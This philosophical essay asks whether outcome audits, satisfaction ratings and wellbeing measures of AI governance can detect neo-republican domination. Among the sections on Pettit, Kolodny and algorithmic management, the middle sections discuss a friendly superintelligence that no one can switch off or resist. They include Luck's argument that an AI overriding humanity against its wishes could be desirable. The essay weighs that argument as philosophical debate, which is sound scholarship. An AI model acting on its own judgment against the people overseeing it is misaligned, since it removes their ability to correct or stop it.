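# Can Welfare-Based Evaluations of AI Governance Detect Domination?

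## Domination and welfare-based evaluation: the basic ideas

Neo-republican political philosophers use "domination" to mean being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses that power. Their standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The law lets the master whip, sell or confine the slave, but the master does none of these things and lets the slave decide when to get up, what to work at and whom to talk to.

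Philosophers disagree about whether this slave is free. If freedom is non-interference, a person is free to the extent that no one actually interferes, so the slave is free in every choice the owner leaves alone. If freedom is non-domination, a person is free when no one holds unchecked power over their basic choices. The slave is never free in this sense, because each of those choices depends on the owner's continuing goodwill. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism*, a slave studies the owner's moods for years, learns to please the owner, and suffers less and less interference. The slave's life is getting better, and a defender of freedom as non-interference has to say that the slave is also getting freer. Neo-republicans deny this because the owner's legal power has not changed.

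This difference between being better off and being freer matters for artificial intelligence. People mostly judge AI systems, and the companies and public bodies that run them, by results, user satisfaction and wellbeing, and a kindly master could do well on all three.

### Pettit's definition

The philosopher Philip Pettit turned the idea into a full political theory in *Republicanism* (1997). On his definition, one agent has dominating power over another to the extent that they have "the capacity to interfere" "on an arbitrary basis" in "certain choices" open to the other person. Gädeke (2020) quotes this definition in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* and calls it seminal.

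According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, an agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Suppose some warehouse workers want to hold a union meeting after their shift. The manager can remove the option by locking the only room. The manager can replace it by docking a day's pay from everyone who attends, since a meeting that costs a day's pay is a different option from a free one. The manager can also misrepresent it by falsely telling the workers that the law forbids the meeting. A flood that stopped the meeting would not be interference, because a flood has no will. A bonus for staying away is not interference either, provided the workers can refuse it, because Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, treats a reward that people can refuse as an extra option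 that leaves the old ones unchanged.

Because domination is defined by a capacity to interfere, it can exist without any actual interference. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks with the employer's permission. Prospect's *Just freedom* retells another example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald has tremendous power over his wife Nora. He denies her nothing, but she is still under his control.

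A capacity counts only if it is more or less ready for use and its holder knows about it. Gädeke illustrates both conditions with a park at twilight. A mugger who has left the gun at home may become a danger later but dominates no one now. A visitor who is unaware of the gun in their bag doesn't dominate anyone either. The dominated person, however, need not know about the capacity. On Pettit's account, someone who discovers years later that a colleague had the power to wreck their career can conclude that they were less free at the time than they had supposed.

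Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, meaning that its holder can use it at will because the people affected have no effective control over its use. The word is awkward, since in ordinary English it suggests caprice or injustice. An employer who dismisses people only for reasons that everyone would accept still has arbitrary power over the staff if nothing but the employer's own judgement keeps things that way. A second employer, who must show good cause before a tribunal that can order the worker's reinstatement, lacks that power, even if both employers dismiss the same number of people for the same reasons for decades.

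Neo-republicans disagree about what sort of check on power is enough. Pettit's more recent work requires that the people affected control it. The political theorist Frank Lovett has argued that publicly known and reliably enforced rules are sufficient. His test case, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018), is a powerful group that agrees to have its privileges written down and to let independent judges enforce them as written. For Lovett, this reduces domination, however unfair the rules remain. On Pettit's account, the weaker groups are still dominated because they have no control over the power that governs them. The definition of arbitrary power given above follows Pettit's standard, which is the more demanding of the two.

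The "certain choices" differ in importance. Someone who takes the last seat in a café has settled a choice for the next customer, but this hardly matters. Power over where that customer lives, works or worships is much more serious. Pettit reserves the strongest complaint for power over the basic liberties, the choices a person needs to function in their own society: speaking, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs, owning and trading things. The list varies with culture and technology. Domination also comes in degrees, depending on how many of these choices a power-holder can interfere with and how serious the obstacles to interfering are.

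### Interference without domination

Taxation interferes with people who would rather keep their money. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham concluded that all coercive law takes away some liberty, even when it protects more than it takes. Neo-republicans disagree because they think interference does not dominate people who control it. In an example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink that evening, he frustrates her wishes, but she controls the interference because he is following her instructions.

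Instructing a state is harder than instructing Bob. Pettit requires that citizens share equally in controlling how the state makes and applies the law, through elections, courts, a free press and open channels of protest. Those who lose a vote can then attribute an unwelcome law to bad luck rather than to a will that is hostile or indifferent to them. But one citizen among millions does not control the state in any meaningful sense. Replying that each has a *fair* share of control seems to bring a moral judgement into a definition that Pettit wants to keep descriptive.

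Interference and domination can therefore come apart in both directions. Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, sets out the four combinations, which the following cases illustrate:

| | Interference | No interference |
|---|---|---|
| **Domination** | A violent assault | The kindly master |
| **No domination** | A law under citizens' shared control | A choice that no one obstructs or could obstruct at will |

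Pettit holds that the kindly master is worse for freedom than the fair law. The historian Quentin Skinner, with whom he was arguing, treated interference and domination as equally opposed to freedom, at least on Pettit's reading. Both would still say that the master dominates. There is also good reason not to dismiss interference altogether, since few people would want to live in a community that regulated their lives in minute detail, even if each regulation were properly made and open to challenge. Non-domination is one good among several, and an arrangement without domination may have other serious faults.

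### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of domination comes from Rome, where a *servus*, or slave, depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master, and a *liber*, or free person, did not. Early modern republicans, among them Machiavelli in Florence and James Harrington and Algernon Sidney in seventeenth-century England, applied this contrast to government. In 1769 Joseph Priestley applied it to the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a country able to make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last. Bentham and the theologian William Paley later helped to replace this idea of liberty with non-interference. Paley objected that the older definitions raised hopes that no government could satisfy. Skinner recovered the older view in historical work that included *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), and Pettit developed it into a contemporary theory. The classical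 writers typically reserved this freedom for native-born men with property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their modern successors drop that restriction, which they regard as a prejudice of the time.

### Welfare-based evaluation

A welfare-based evaluation judges a system or policy by how well the people it affects fare. Someone can do one without accepting welfarism, the view that states of affairs should be ranked only by the welfare of the individuals in them. For example, a regulator may care about rights but collect only welfare data.

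Such evaluations of AI take three main forms. An outcome-based audit checks a system's results against a standard. It might compare the proportions of male and female applicants whom a screening program passes on to interview. Satisfaction ratings record what users think of the system, as when a chatbot's developer counts the thumbs-up clicks on its answers. Wellbeing measures assess the user's life rather than the product. Researchers might ask users of a companion chatbot how lonely they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, before they start using it and again after three months. These measures can disagree, since a user can rate the companion highly every day and still become lonelier over those months.

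The kindly master's household could score well on every one of these. An auditor would find no whippings, and the slaves might speak warmly of the owner and report being content. Josiah Ober, a political theorist and historian, applied the point to AI and social media in a 2021 talk, arguing that a master with a huge number of "likes" is still a master. Unlike Pettit, Ober follows Aristotle in holding that people flourish only when they use reason and speech to govern themselves together, so life under a master is worse even for someone who feels happy. If welfare means flourishing in this sense, domination lowers it, but a questionnaire about mood or life satisfaction would detect the loss only if the loss also changed how people felt.

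### Rule by AI and the governing of AI

The phrase "AI governance" covers two things, and domination can occur in both. One is rule by AI systems, where software makes decisions that people must live under. The economist Yanis Varoufakis describes warehouses and delivery firms where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, algorithms have replaced human managers. The algorithms assign workloads, generate efficiency standards, and cut the paid hours of workers who miss those standards, or even fire them. The workers typically cannot contest these decisions. This leaves open whether the power in such a warehouse belongs to the software or to the firm that installed it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that even a superintelligent AI that was friendly to people would be their master.

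The other is the governing of AI, meaning the laws, regulators and company policies that determine what AI systems may do and who may use them. The power-holder might be a ministry that can withdraw a medical chatbot from the patients who rely on it, or a developer that can rewrite its assistant's rules overnight. Evaluators can apply the same measures to these bodies as to the software. For example, they can compare error rates before and after a new rule, or check whether users are happier under it.

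Suppose two warehouses run the same scheduling software. Their workers have the same hours, pay and injury rates, the same people lose their jobs for the same reasons, and the staff give identical answers to surveys about their work and lives. In one, the firm can change the software's standards whenever it likes, and no one can appeal. In the other, workers can take any change or dismissal to an independent panel with the power to reverse it, though the panel has so far found nothing to reverse. If such a pair is possible, no one could tell from the scores alone which firm dominates its workers. For both rule by AI and the governing of AI, the question is whether two arrangements could score the same on every outcome-based audit, satisfaction rating and wellbeing measure while only one of them dominates the people it affects.

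## Why a benevolent master is said to dominate

The republican verdict on the kindly master rests on an argument with five steps:

1. A person is free in a choice only if they can make it as they wish without depending on anyone else's permission.
2. A person depends on another agent's permission whenever that agent has the power to interfere in the choice and nothing outside the agent's own will checks that power.
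3. A master has the power to interfere in nearly all of a slave's choices.
4. A master's kindness belongs to the master's own will, so it is not a check from outside.
5. Therefore even the kindest master dominates the slave, and the slave is unfree.

In the American South before the Civil War, law and custom gave slave owners the same wide discretion to use violence, whatever their private feelings about slavery and whether or not they made money from it. According to Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, people who owned no one also helped to maintain owners' power, for example the northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act.

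The more contentious claim is that kindness is not a check on a master's power. Pettit's reason, quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), is that someone who believes interference to be wrong may still do it, out of weakness of will or malice. The restraint therefore has to come from something other than goodwill. Pettit allows one kind of inner restraint, a disabling one such as a phobia, because it puts the act out of the person's reach, which kindness doesn't do. In one of his illustrations, a visitor gets through a row of open doors only because each door's keeper, who could shut it at will, leaves it open.

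Lovett and Pettit express the same demand as a requirement of robust protection. A slave is protected only if, under the same laws and institutions, the slave could still choose if the master's wishes changed. They also consider changes in what the slave wants, since a slave who happens to want only what the master permits will meet no interference either.

Some critics dispute whether domination exists in cases like this, or say that on the republican definition it exists everywhere. Others accept that the master dominates but deny that this is always bad, or think that some other wrong matters more. Anyone trying to detect domination needs to settle only whether it exists, because how bad it is matters later, when deciding what to do about it.

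### A friendly superintelligence

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many later writers on the dangers of AI have asked how to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, would care about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving this "Friendly AI problem" would leave humanity unfree, like a pet that has the run of the house but whose owner can withdraw the privilege at any time.

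One reply to the charge of domination is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this served our interests. This reply has some force against Pettit's 1997 wording, under which interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator, and that such power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. Pettit's later definition makes this answer easier to defend because it requires control by the people affected, and serving their interests doesn't give them control.

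A more modest AI might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, as a civil service is supposed to do. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. A government has to justify itself to its citizens, and if they remain unconvinced they must be able to stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Suppose the residents of a valley tell a superintelligence that they don't want a dam, and it drops the plan. The next year it consults them again, hears the same objections and builds the dam. If no one could have stopped it, the residents got their way in the first year only because it chose to comply.

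Sparrow's argument depends on an assumption he takes from the literature on superintelligence, that a superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. An AI that people could reliably switch off, or whose operator had to obey a court, would need a separate assessment.

Suppose an AI were guaranteed never to want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, along with ordinary ideas about free will and possibility. He still thinks the AI would dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to.

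Sparrow makes an exception for an AI that *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. The difference between never wanting something and being unable to want it is small, but it fits Pettit's remark about phobias. Sparrow doubts that the exception would help us much. He is unsure whether something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, and therefore whether it would be genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also increase the danger that its idea of our interests differed from ours, and an AI unable to act against our interests *as it understood them* might still override us constantly.

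This exception is a problem for anyone who judges an AI by its conduct. Three AIs might behave identically for a century even if the first could harm people but chooses not to, the second could but never wants to, and the third is incapable of wanting to. On Sparrow's account, only the third leaves people free, and nobody could identify it from its behaviour.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But he allows that there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become an AI's pet, as long as people recognise what they are giving up.

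### Could domination be worth accepting?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and asks whether that would be so bad. Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument as follows. We should want to be free, so we should want nothing to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist.

Luck then replaces the AI with God. To avoid depending on any one religion, Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would know which action was best and would have no irrational impulse to do anything else, so it would also be perfectly good. Sparrow's points all seem to apply to God too. God's interference would be benevolent, but the people subject to it would not control it. God might consult them, but they could not remove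 God from power, and they could hardly meet God as equals.

The parallel also weakens Sparrow's doubt about hardwired motives. A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, yet philosophers don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. Luck adds that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. An AI might therefore be an agent even if it cannot want to harm us.

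If Sparrow's argument is sound, we should not want God to exist. Anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of the premises. A republican without that hope can accept the conclusion, so the parallel won't persuade everyone. Luck's other argument does not depend on religion.

Luck compares two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and, despite its efforts, become decadent and fearful. They decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. This second AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks its future is plainly the better one.

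Luck therefore qualifies the premise that we should want to be free. Luck argues that we should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, so that something could still dominate us for the right reasons. The ideal dominator would leave people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. It would tolerate a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

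The two futures strongly support giving something the power to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but they offer weaker support for leaving that power unchecked. A court can imprison a murderer without dominating anyone if citizens control the law it applies. Luck's story seems to exclude this solution because humanity as a whole is the aggressor, and a check controlled by humans would have let the attack go ahead. But the threatened civilisations could share control of the AI, which could then rescue them without being free to do whatever it liked.

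Luck also appeals to parenthood, drawing on Gheaus's *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (2021). Gheaus argues that parents dominate their children and that no one could end this completely without harming the children. Young children cannot control how adults use power over them, so Gheaus uses an older definition, on which power is arbitrary if its holder can use it with impunity in ways that fail to track the interests of the person under it. Parents need some of this power because they make countless decisions each day, often quickly, and constant monitoring would destroy the closeness that children need. Children therefore have an interest in growing up with people who hold some dominating power over them, but no interest in those people using it against them.

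Gheaus calls this domination regrettable and wants as little of it as possible. Under this proposal, parents could no longer shut other caring adults out of a child's life, except for the child's sake. Early day care would be compulsory, and every child would have something like a secular godparent. If care at home failed, the child could then turn to another adult who already knew and cared for them.

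So Gheaus's work supports only part of what Luck wants from it. Luck acknowledges that children's immaturity can justify forms of control that would be wrong between adults, and does not claim that humans relate to a superintelligence as children do to parents. Gheaus accepts parental power only because children cannot get the same care without it. In a blog post, *Having slaves and raising children*, Gheaus observes that a benevolent slave-owner who has read Pettit can free the slaves, whereas a parent who handed a child over to the state would hardly benefit the child. A defender of dominating AI would have to show that the AI is more like the parent than the slave-owner, because people could not get the same benefits from a system they controlled.

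Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. This does not change the question of whether welfare-based evaluations can detect domination, because Luck and Sparrow agree that the AI dominates. Anyone who wanted optimal freedom would also need to know how much domination there was before deciding whether to accept it.

### Domination or inferiority?

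The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong in the kindly master's household but thinks republicans have misidentified it. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) restates his claim from *The Pecking Order* (2023) that the concern with domination conflates two complaints, one about how well people are protected against invasion by others and one about social hierarchy, in which one person stands beneath another. He thinks the second better explains our reaction to slavery.

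One person is another's inferior, in this sense, when the other has greater power or authority, or receives greater regard without having earned it. The inequality is objectionable unless something tempers it. *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) gives the examples of a flight attendant, whose authority over passengers is confined to a particular setting, and a teacher, who can tell students to do only certain things. Being able to leave also tempers the inequality. Icardi illustrates the disagreement with the philosopher Matthew Kramer's thought experiment about a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community. The giant has no wish to do so and moves to a nearby hill to stay out of the way. Republicans generally say that the giant still dominates the community, while on Kolodny's view no one there is the giant's inferior.

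Pettit replies that words such as "master" and "despot" refer to people who have power over others. Such people usually rank higher too, but that is because everyone knows about their power. He doesn't think either side has misunderstood slavery, which is wrong in several ways. Domination and subordination (his term for Kolodny's inferiority) are different complaints, and either can apply without the other.

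Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and Nora from *A Doll's House*. As he reads Kolodny, a stronger party subordinates a weaker one only if the stronger uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker submits to it. If Torvald wishes Nora nothing but good and regrets the power that the law gives him, then her problem, understood as subordination, is solved, and reformers have a weaker case for changing marriage law. Nora could also help solve it by becoming indifferent or defiant, so Pettit complains that Kolodny's view invites people to blame the weak for their position.

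Pettit may be overstating how far subordination depends on attitudes. Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* cites Kolodny's book for the idea that people who discovered their inferiority would object even to the period when they were unaware of it. If that is Kolodny's view, inferiority, like domination, can go unnoticed, and the contrast between the two is smaller than Pettit suggests.

Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors and inferiors. He thinks it is a kind of category mistake to rank a citizen beneath the state, although the officials who run the state can subordinate citizens. Presumably a company or a superintelligence could not be our superior either. Pettit notes that Kolodny does allow for a separate complaint about being subject to an "alien" power, but considers it less serious. Someone who took this view could still agree with Sparrow that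 a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, while holding that a human master would wrong us more.

### Power and mere possibility

Kolodny also objects to the definition itself. He calls republicans "possibilists" because they seem to worry about what happens in an imaginary world where the kindly master turns nasty. He thinks people should care about what happens in the actual world.

Pettit answers by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* such an agent might arise. Suppose it is possible for a company to rewrite its AI assistant's rules overnight. Even if no one there plans to, its customers are under that power today. It is also possible that a superintelligence able to interfere in everyone's lives will exist, but no such agent exists now to dominate anyone.

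Both situations give people reason to worry, and more reason the likelier the harm is. In the company's case, Pettit says, people can also complain that someone already has power over them, however unlikely that power is to be used. Some philosophers think that only the likelihood of interference matters. On Pettit's view, Sparrow's argument is a warning about future domination, and the power AI developers have now needs a separate argument.

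With this distinction, republicans can also answer the charge that they care about imaginary worlds. A glass is fragile even if no one ever drops it. We explain its fragility by what would happen if someone did, but the fragility is a fact about the glass as it is now. Likewise, a master's power is a fact about the master's present position, and we can inspect the laws that create it.

A person can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make someone immune to a disease simply by being in the blood, even if the person has never heard of them. People can also lack legal protection without knowing it. Similarly, *Being Free, Feeling Free*, a paper on race and gender, holds that someone who wrongly believes she is a slave is still free, and that feeling unfree is at most a clue to domination, because domination consists in being subject to uncontrolled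 power.

The rule that a power-holder must know about the power can have odd results. Suppose a company has never noticed a flaw in its software that would let it lock customers out of their homes. When an engineer discovers the flaw and tells the managers, the company begins to dominate those customers. Nothing in the customers' lives has changed, and they would answer any question about how they are doing just as they would have before.

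### Is domination everywhere?

Several philosophers have argued that the republican definition implies that everyone dominates everyone else, which would make it pointless to try to detect domination. Simpson gives the argument in detail.

Suppose a slave has three masters, who all happen to be benevolent. None of them is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. Simpson argues that they jointly dominate the slave, for the same reasons that a single kind master would. The slave acts only with their permission, has good reason to keep them happy, and has only their goodwill for protection.

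This reasoning doesn't depend on the masters' legal title, so it should apply to any group that could overpower someone by acting together, such as café customers who could throw out a stranger. Simpson's most serious example is a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely given up the caste system and the Dalit no longer thinks about being attacked. If the villagers' convictions don't count as a check on their power, they still dominate the Dalit. By the same reasoning, people dominate kings and generals, since anyone in society lives among others who could gang up on them.

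Simpson thinks that Pettit can't give the obvious answer, that an unorganised crowd has no power until it organises, because of what he says about the state. Pettit holds that the state can interfere with anyone, and that its citizens' ability to resist it together, by revolution if necessary, is what finally stops it from dominating them. Yet citizens in a peaceful democracy have not organised a revolution. If they lack the power to resist the state, it dominates them all. If they have that power without being organised, they must also have the power to interfere with any one of them.

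Kolodny makes a similar point by asking whether you would be encroached on if every other will were set on encroaching on you. He thinks the answer is plausibly yes, and infers that republicans can offer no escape from domination. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

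Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a group don't necessarily have the power that the group would have. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, though no one could alone. They grant Simpson that two of these neighbours would each like to attack her and would be glad of an accomplice. Even so, the pair can't act together until each knows what the other wants and knows that the other knows it. They also need a plan that is obvious to both, such as a place and time to meet. Asking a neighbour to help with an assault is risky in a reasonably healthy society, so they will probably never find out about each other. They may become a threat, but they don't have the power yet.

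When a group meets these conditions, Lovett and Pettit call it a "capable team" and agree that it dominates people even if it never acts. Their example is a café in a southern American state in the early twentieth century. A Black customer comes in, and the white customers all know that if one of them orders the newcomer out, the others will join in. They have this power over the newcomer even while they do nothing.

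Lovett and Pettit can use the same reasoning to explain how citizens can have power over the government without having it over one another. In a healthy democracy, people know that a protest against serious government abuse would find wide support, and civic groups watch for such abuse and are ready to raise the alarm. The same citizens are not similarly prepared to attack a random individual.

The reply works well for strangers in a park, but less well for three masters who dine together every night and could agree on an attack in a single conversation. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave would have good reason to fear these masters, but only because they are likely to acquire the power, not because they already have it. Simpson had already objected to moves of this kind. The need to humour the powerful was part of what made domination seem bad, and here the slave has that need without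 being dominated on Lovett and Pettit's account. The objection seems right to me only for close-knit groups, where there is very little difference between having a power and being about to have it.

 Between strangers that line is much clearer.

Icardi proposes a different way out, based on Gädeke's view that power counts as domination only when lasting social structures support it. A mugger who catches someone alone in a park has an opportunity that ends when a passer-by turns up, whereas a man who threatens a woman in a sexist society has that society's norms behind him. On this view, the random pair of neighbours would not dominate the jogger even if they found each other. Kolodny responds that Gädeke's theory is really about social hierarchy, the focus he had recommended all along. It is also unclear what the theory implies for a gentle giant or a superintelligence, whose power would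 come from its own abilities rather than from social norms.

Simpson concludes that free people have to rely partly on one another's civic virtue. This conclusion threatens the original argument more than anything in Luck or Sparrow, because it allows good character to count as protection. As Simpson points out, if an inner check were enough, the kindly master's slave would no longer be an example of unfreedom. Anyone looking for domination would then have to assess the master's character as well as the law.

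Republicans can resist that conclusion if Lovett and Pettit are right about unorganised groups. But their reply does not apply to a single owner, or to a company that can change its software's standards at will, because such a power-holder is already organised, knows what it can do and can act without anyone else's help.

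## Who holds the power when AI is involved

In a slave-owner's household, the owner clearly holds the power, but it is less clear who holds it in a warehouse where software sets the shifts. The power to cut a worker's hours might belong to the software, the company that developed it, the firm that runs the warehouse, or the state whose labour law lets the firm use it. An evaluator who misidentifies the holder will look for checks on the wrong party.

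### What makes something a power-holder

On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably, though not always, achieve some goal as circumstances change, guided by its own representation of those circumstances. To dominate, it must also know about its power, since otherwise it couldn't interfere at will.

Groups can meet this standard too. A local council that looks for ways to make roads, schools and beaches safer is what Pettit calls a plan-making agent, because it works out a new plan for each problem that comes up. The lifesavers it hires are a plan-taking agent, because they have a ready-made plan for each of a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a rip current. Pettit thinks either group could dominate people. The lifesavers would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

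Companies and states clearly qualify as agents capable of domination. They have goals, they adjust their plans, and the people who run them know roughly what they can do to others. Even Kolodny, who rejects much of the republican view, accepts that a state's actions are coordinated enough for it to have a will.

A credit-scoring model doesn't qualify as an agent that holds power. It turns an application into a number, and does nothing if the bank ignores that number. Maas (2025) remarks in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that an algorithmic system can count as an agent because it changes state depending on who interacts with it, but that criterion would also include a vending machine. Elsewhere, Maas treats calling technology an agent as shorthand, because the output of these systems depends on the people who build and use them.

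AI agents are a harder case. These programs, usually built around a language model, carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. If one route fails, they often try another, which looks like planning. Suppose a landlord lets such an agent manage its flats, with authority to send eviction notices. The agent's instructions list the actions open to it, and it uses that list to choose its next step. If knowing about its power requires consciousness, it is uncertain whether the agent knows. But Pettit's reason for requiring knowledge concerns what an agent can do at will, and for that it seems enough that the agent can take its power into account when it acts.

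The landlord can still rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off, which protects the landlord but not the tenants. A plantation overseer had power over the slaves even though the owner could dismiss him at any time. An AI agent might likewise have power over the tenants wherever its instructions leave it a choice. The landlord has more power, because it can remove those choices or make them differently, so an evaluator should start with the landlord.

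That order makes sense only while someone can switch the agent off. In Sparrow's superintelligence case no one can, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the usual republican remedies would then fail. When an institution dominates people, republicans want to reform it, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Unelected bodies can be compatible with freedom because the people they act for are still capable of monitoring and overruling them. If an AI's power came simply from being far more capable than its overseers, no new mandate would remove that power. According to the paper, Pettit's theory as it stands probably cannot explain what it would mean to contest such an agent's decisions.

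### Developers, deployers and the state

For most systems in use today, the main candidates for holding power are organisations. Maas explains their power through dependence, an approach borrowed from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. One person depends on another when they cannot take the action that would achieve their goal and the other person can. Someone who wants a loan cannot approve it themselves, so they depend on the bank, which gives the bank power over them.

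If the bank relies on a model, Maas argues, the people who developed the model share in the bank's power. They include the programmers and the managers who decided what error rate was acceptable. No single programmer has much influence, so Maas attributes the power to all of them together. Pettit's definition allows this for a company's employees, who act as one body, but not for a volunteer who has never heard of the bank and whose open-source code ended up in the model.

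Maas thinks that dependence becomes domination when people cannot hold those with power over them to account, and that machine learning makes this likely. If a bank refused most past loan applicants from one postcode, a model trained on those decisions may learn to refuse new applicants from there, and the new refusals may become training data in turn. No one chose this rule, and it may be hard to say who is responsible for it. The domination is worse if there is only one bank, or if the applicant needs the loan for a home rather than for spare cash.

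Even when it is hard to find anyone to blame for a refusal, it can be easy to find who has power over it. The bank can stop using the model tomorrow, and the developer can retrain it. An evaluator looking for domination needs to know who could change the outcome, even if no one intended it.

The power also doesn't disappear when its holder explains how it works. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, imagines a dictator who tells his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand him better but still can't stop him. Maas therefore wants the law to give the public a say in how organisations design these systems.

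The state can regulate an AI system or run one itself. As a regulator, it decides whether the loan applicant has anywhere to appeal. The Dutch authorities ran a system themselves, using software to help decide who received childcare benefits, and it was more likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. A private landlord and a welfare office might buy the same program, but tenants would need checks on the landlord, and claimants would need checks on the welfare office.

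Maas uses the Dutch case to ask whom such a system dominates. It might be everyone who could ever apply for the benefit, everyone who has applied, or only the immigrants the system treated worse. Maas answers more broadly that everyone in a modern digital society is exposed to domination, because companies can release new technology before there are rules for it, and people who escape one product are still vulnerable to the next.

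This answer blurs Pettit's distinction between an existing agent's power and the possibility that such an agent will appear. A company that has released an unregulated product may have power over its users now, but "the next innovator" is not yet anyone in particular. Maas can call exposure to a future innovator domination only by accepting that social and economic structures can dominate people, which Pettit denies.

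### Automation as a restraint on officials

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automation can take away someone's power as well as add to it. It considers governments that replace officials' discretion with an automated process, from cameras that issue traffic tickets to software that helps decide on bail.

Sparks and Jayaram start with the discretion that officials have under ordinary law. Suppose the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", a standard that citizens had an equal say in adopting, and anyone can challenge a search afterwards. Since the standard is vague, courts will often defer to the officer. Pettit would accept such discretion if people could contest decisions, the law punished abuse and citizens had good reason to trust the police. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the person being searched is still at the mercy of someone else's will. Republicans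 could once call this unavoidable because laws can't apply themselves, but software weakens that excuse.

They give three reasons why automation should reduce domination.

An automated system has no will or intentions, so it can't be a dominating agent. But Sparks and Jayaram agree that it sometimes merely carries out the will of whoever designed it. Their example is a bank's lending algorithm, when its criteria serve the bank's interests, customers can't contest the results, and the public has no control over the bank's officials. They think automation promotes freedom only if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest its decisions, and those decisions are based only on factors that everyone could accept. In a footnote about blame, they set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they considered remote from present concerns. A welfare office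 that used an AI agent to handle claims would have to reconsider that exception.

**It leaves no room for discretion.** The same rule applies whichever official is on duty, so people can find out how it affects them and plan around it. Sparks and Jayaram think this is an improvement even if the designers have too much power, because designers set general rules in advance instead of deciding case by case. They concede that people can anticipate the results only if the system is transparent enough. Appeals to a human also bring back some discretion. They suggest governments could automate appeals too, though they think it is already a gain if the initial decision doesn't depend on an official's will.

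This reason is convincing for a speed camera but less so for a model like the bank's, which may treat like cases alike according to a rule that no one can state. And if its designers can retrain it whenever they like, they haven't really committed themselves to anything in advance.

**Automated decision-making does better on Pettit's eyeball test**, the test of whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. No one has to flatter a machine or worry about its mood. Yet Sparks and Jayaram expect most people to feel uneasy at the thought of a machine sentencing them to prison, even if the sentence is just. People can criticise an automated decision, but it makes no sense to resent the system. A judge has power over the defendant but is open to the defendant's blame, so each is somewhat vulnerable to the other. The designer of an automated system is further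 away and can more easily claim not to have foreseen the result. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much this matters for freedom. The test is also difficult to apply here because a claimant with no reason to fear the software may have good reason to fear the minister who sets its thresholds.

### Advertising and social media

Advertising and social media algorithms meet few of Sparks and Jayaram's conditions. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that these algorithms, and the companies behind them, dominate people both as individuals and as members of political communities.

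One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because otherwise adverts for rings might follow him across his devices and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has already changed his behaviour, like a slave who flatters a master. This example is weak by Hamilton's own standard. Hamilton says that a passenger who unknowingly takes someone's favourite seat on the Metro doesn't violate that person's freedom. Presumably no one at the advertising company knows about the proposal, so an advert that gave it away would be a similar accident.

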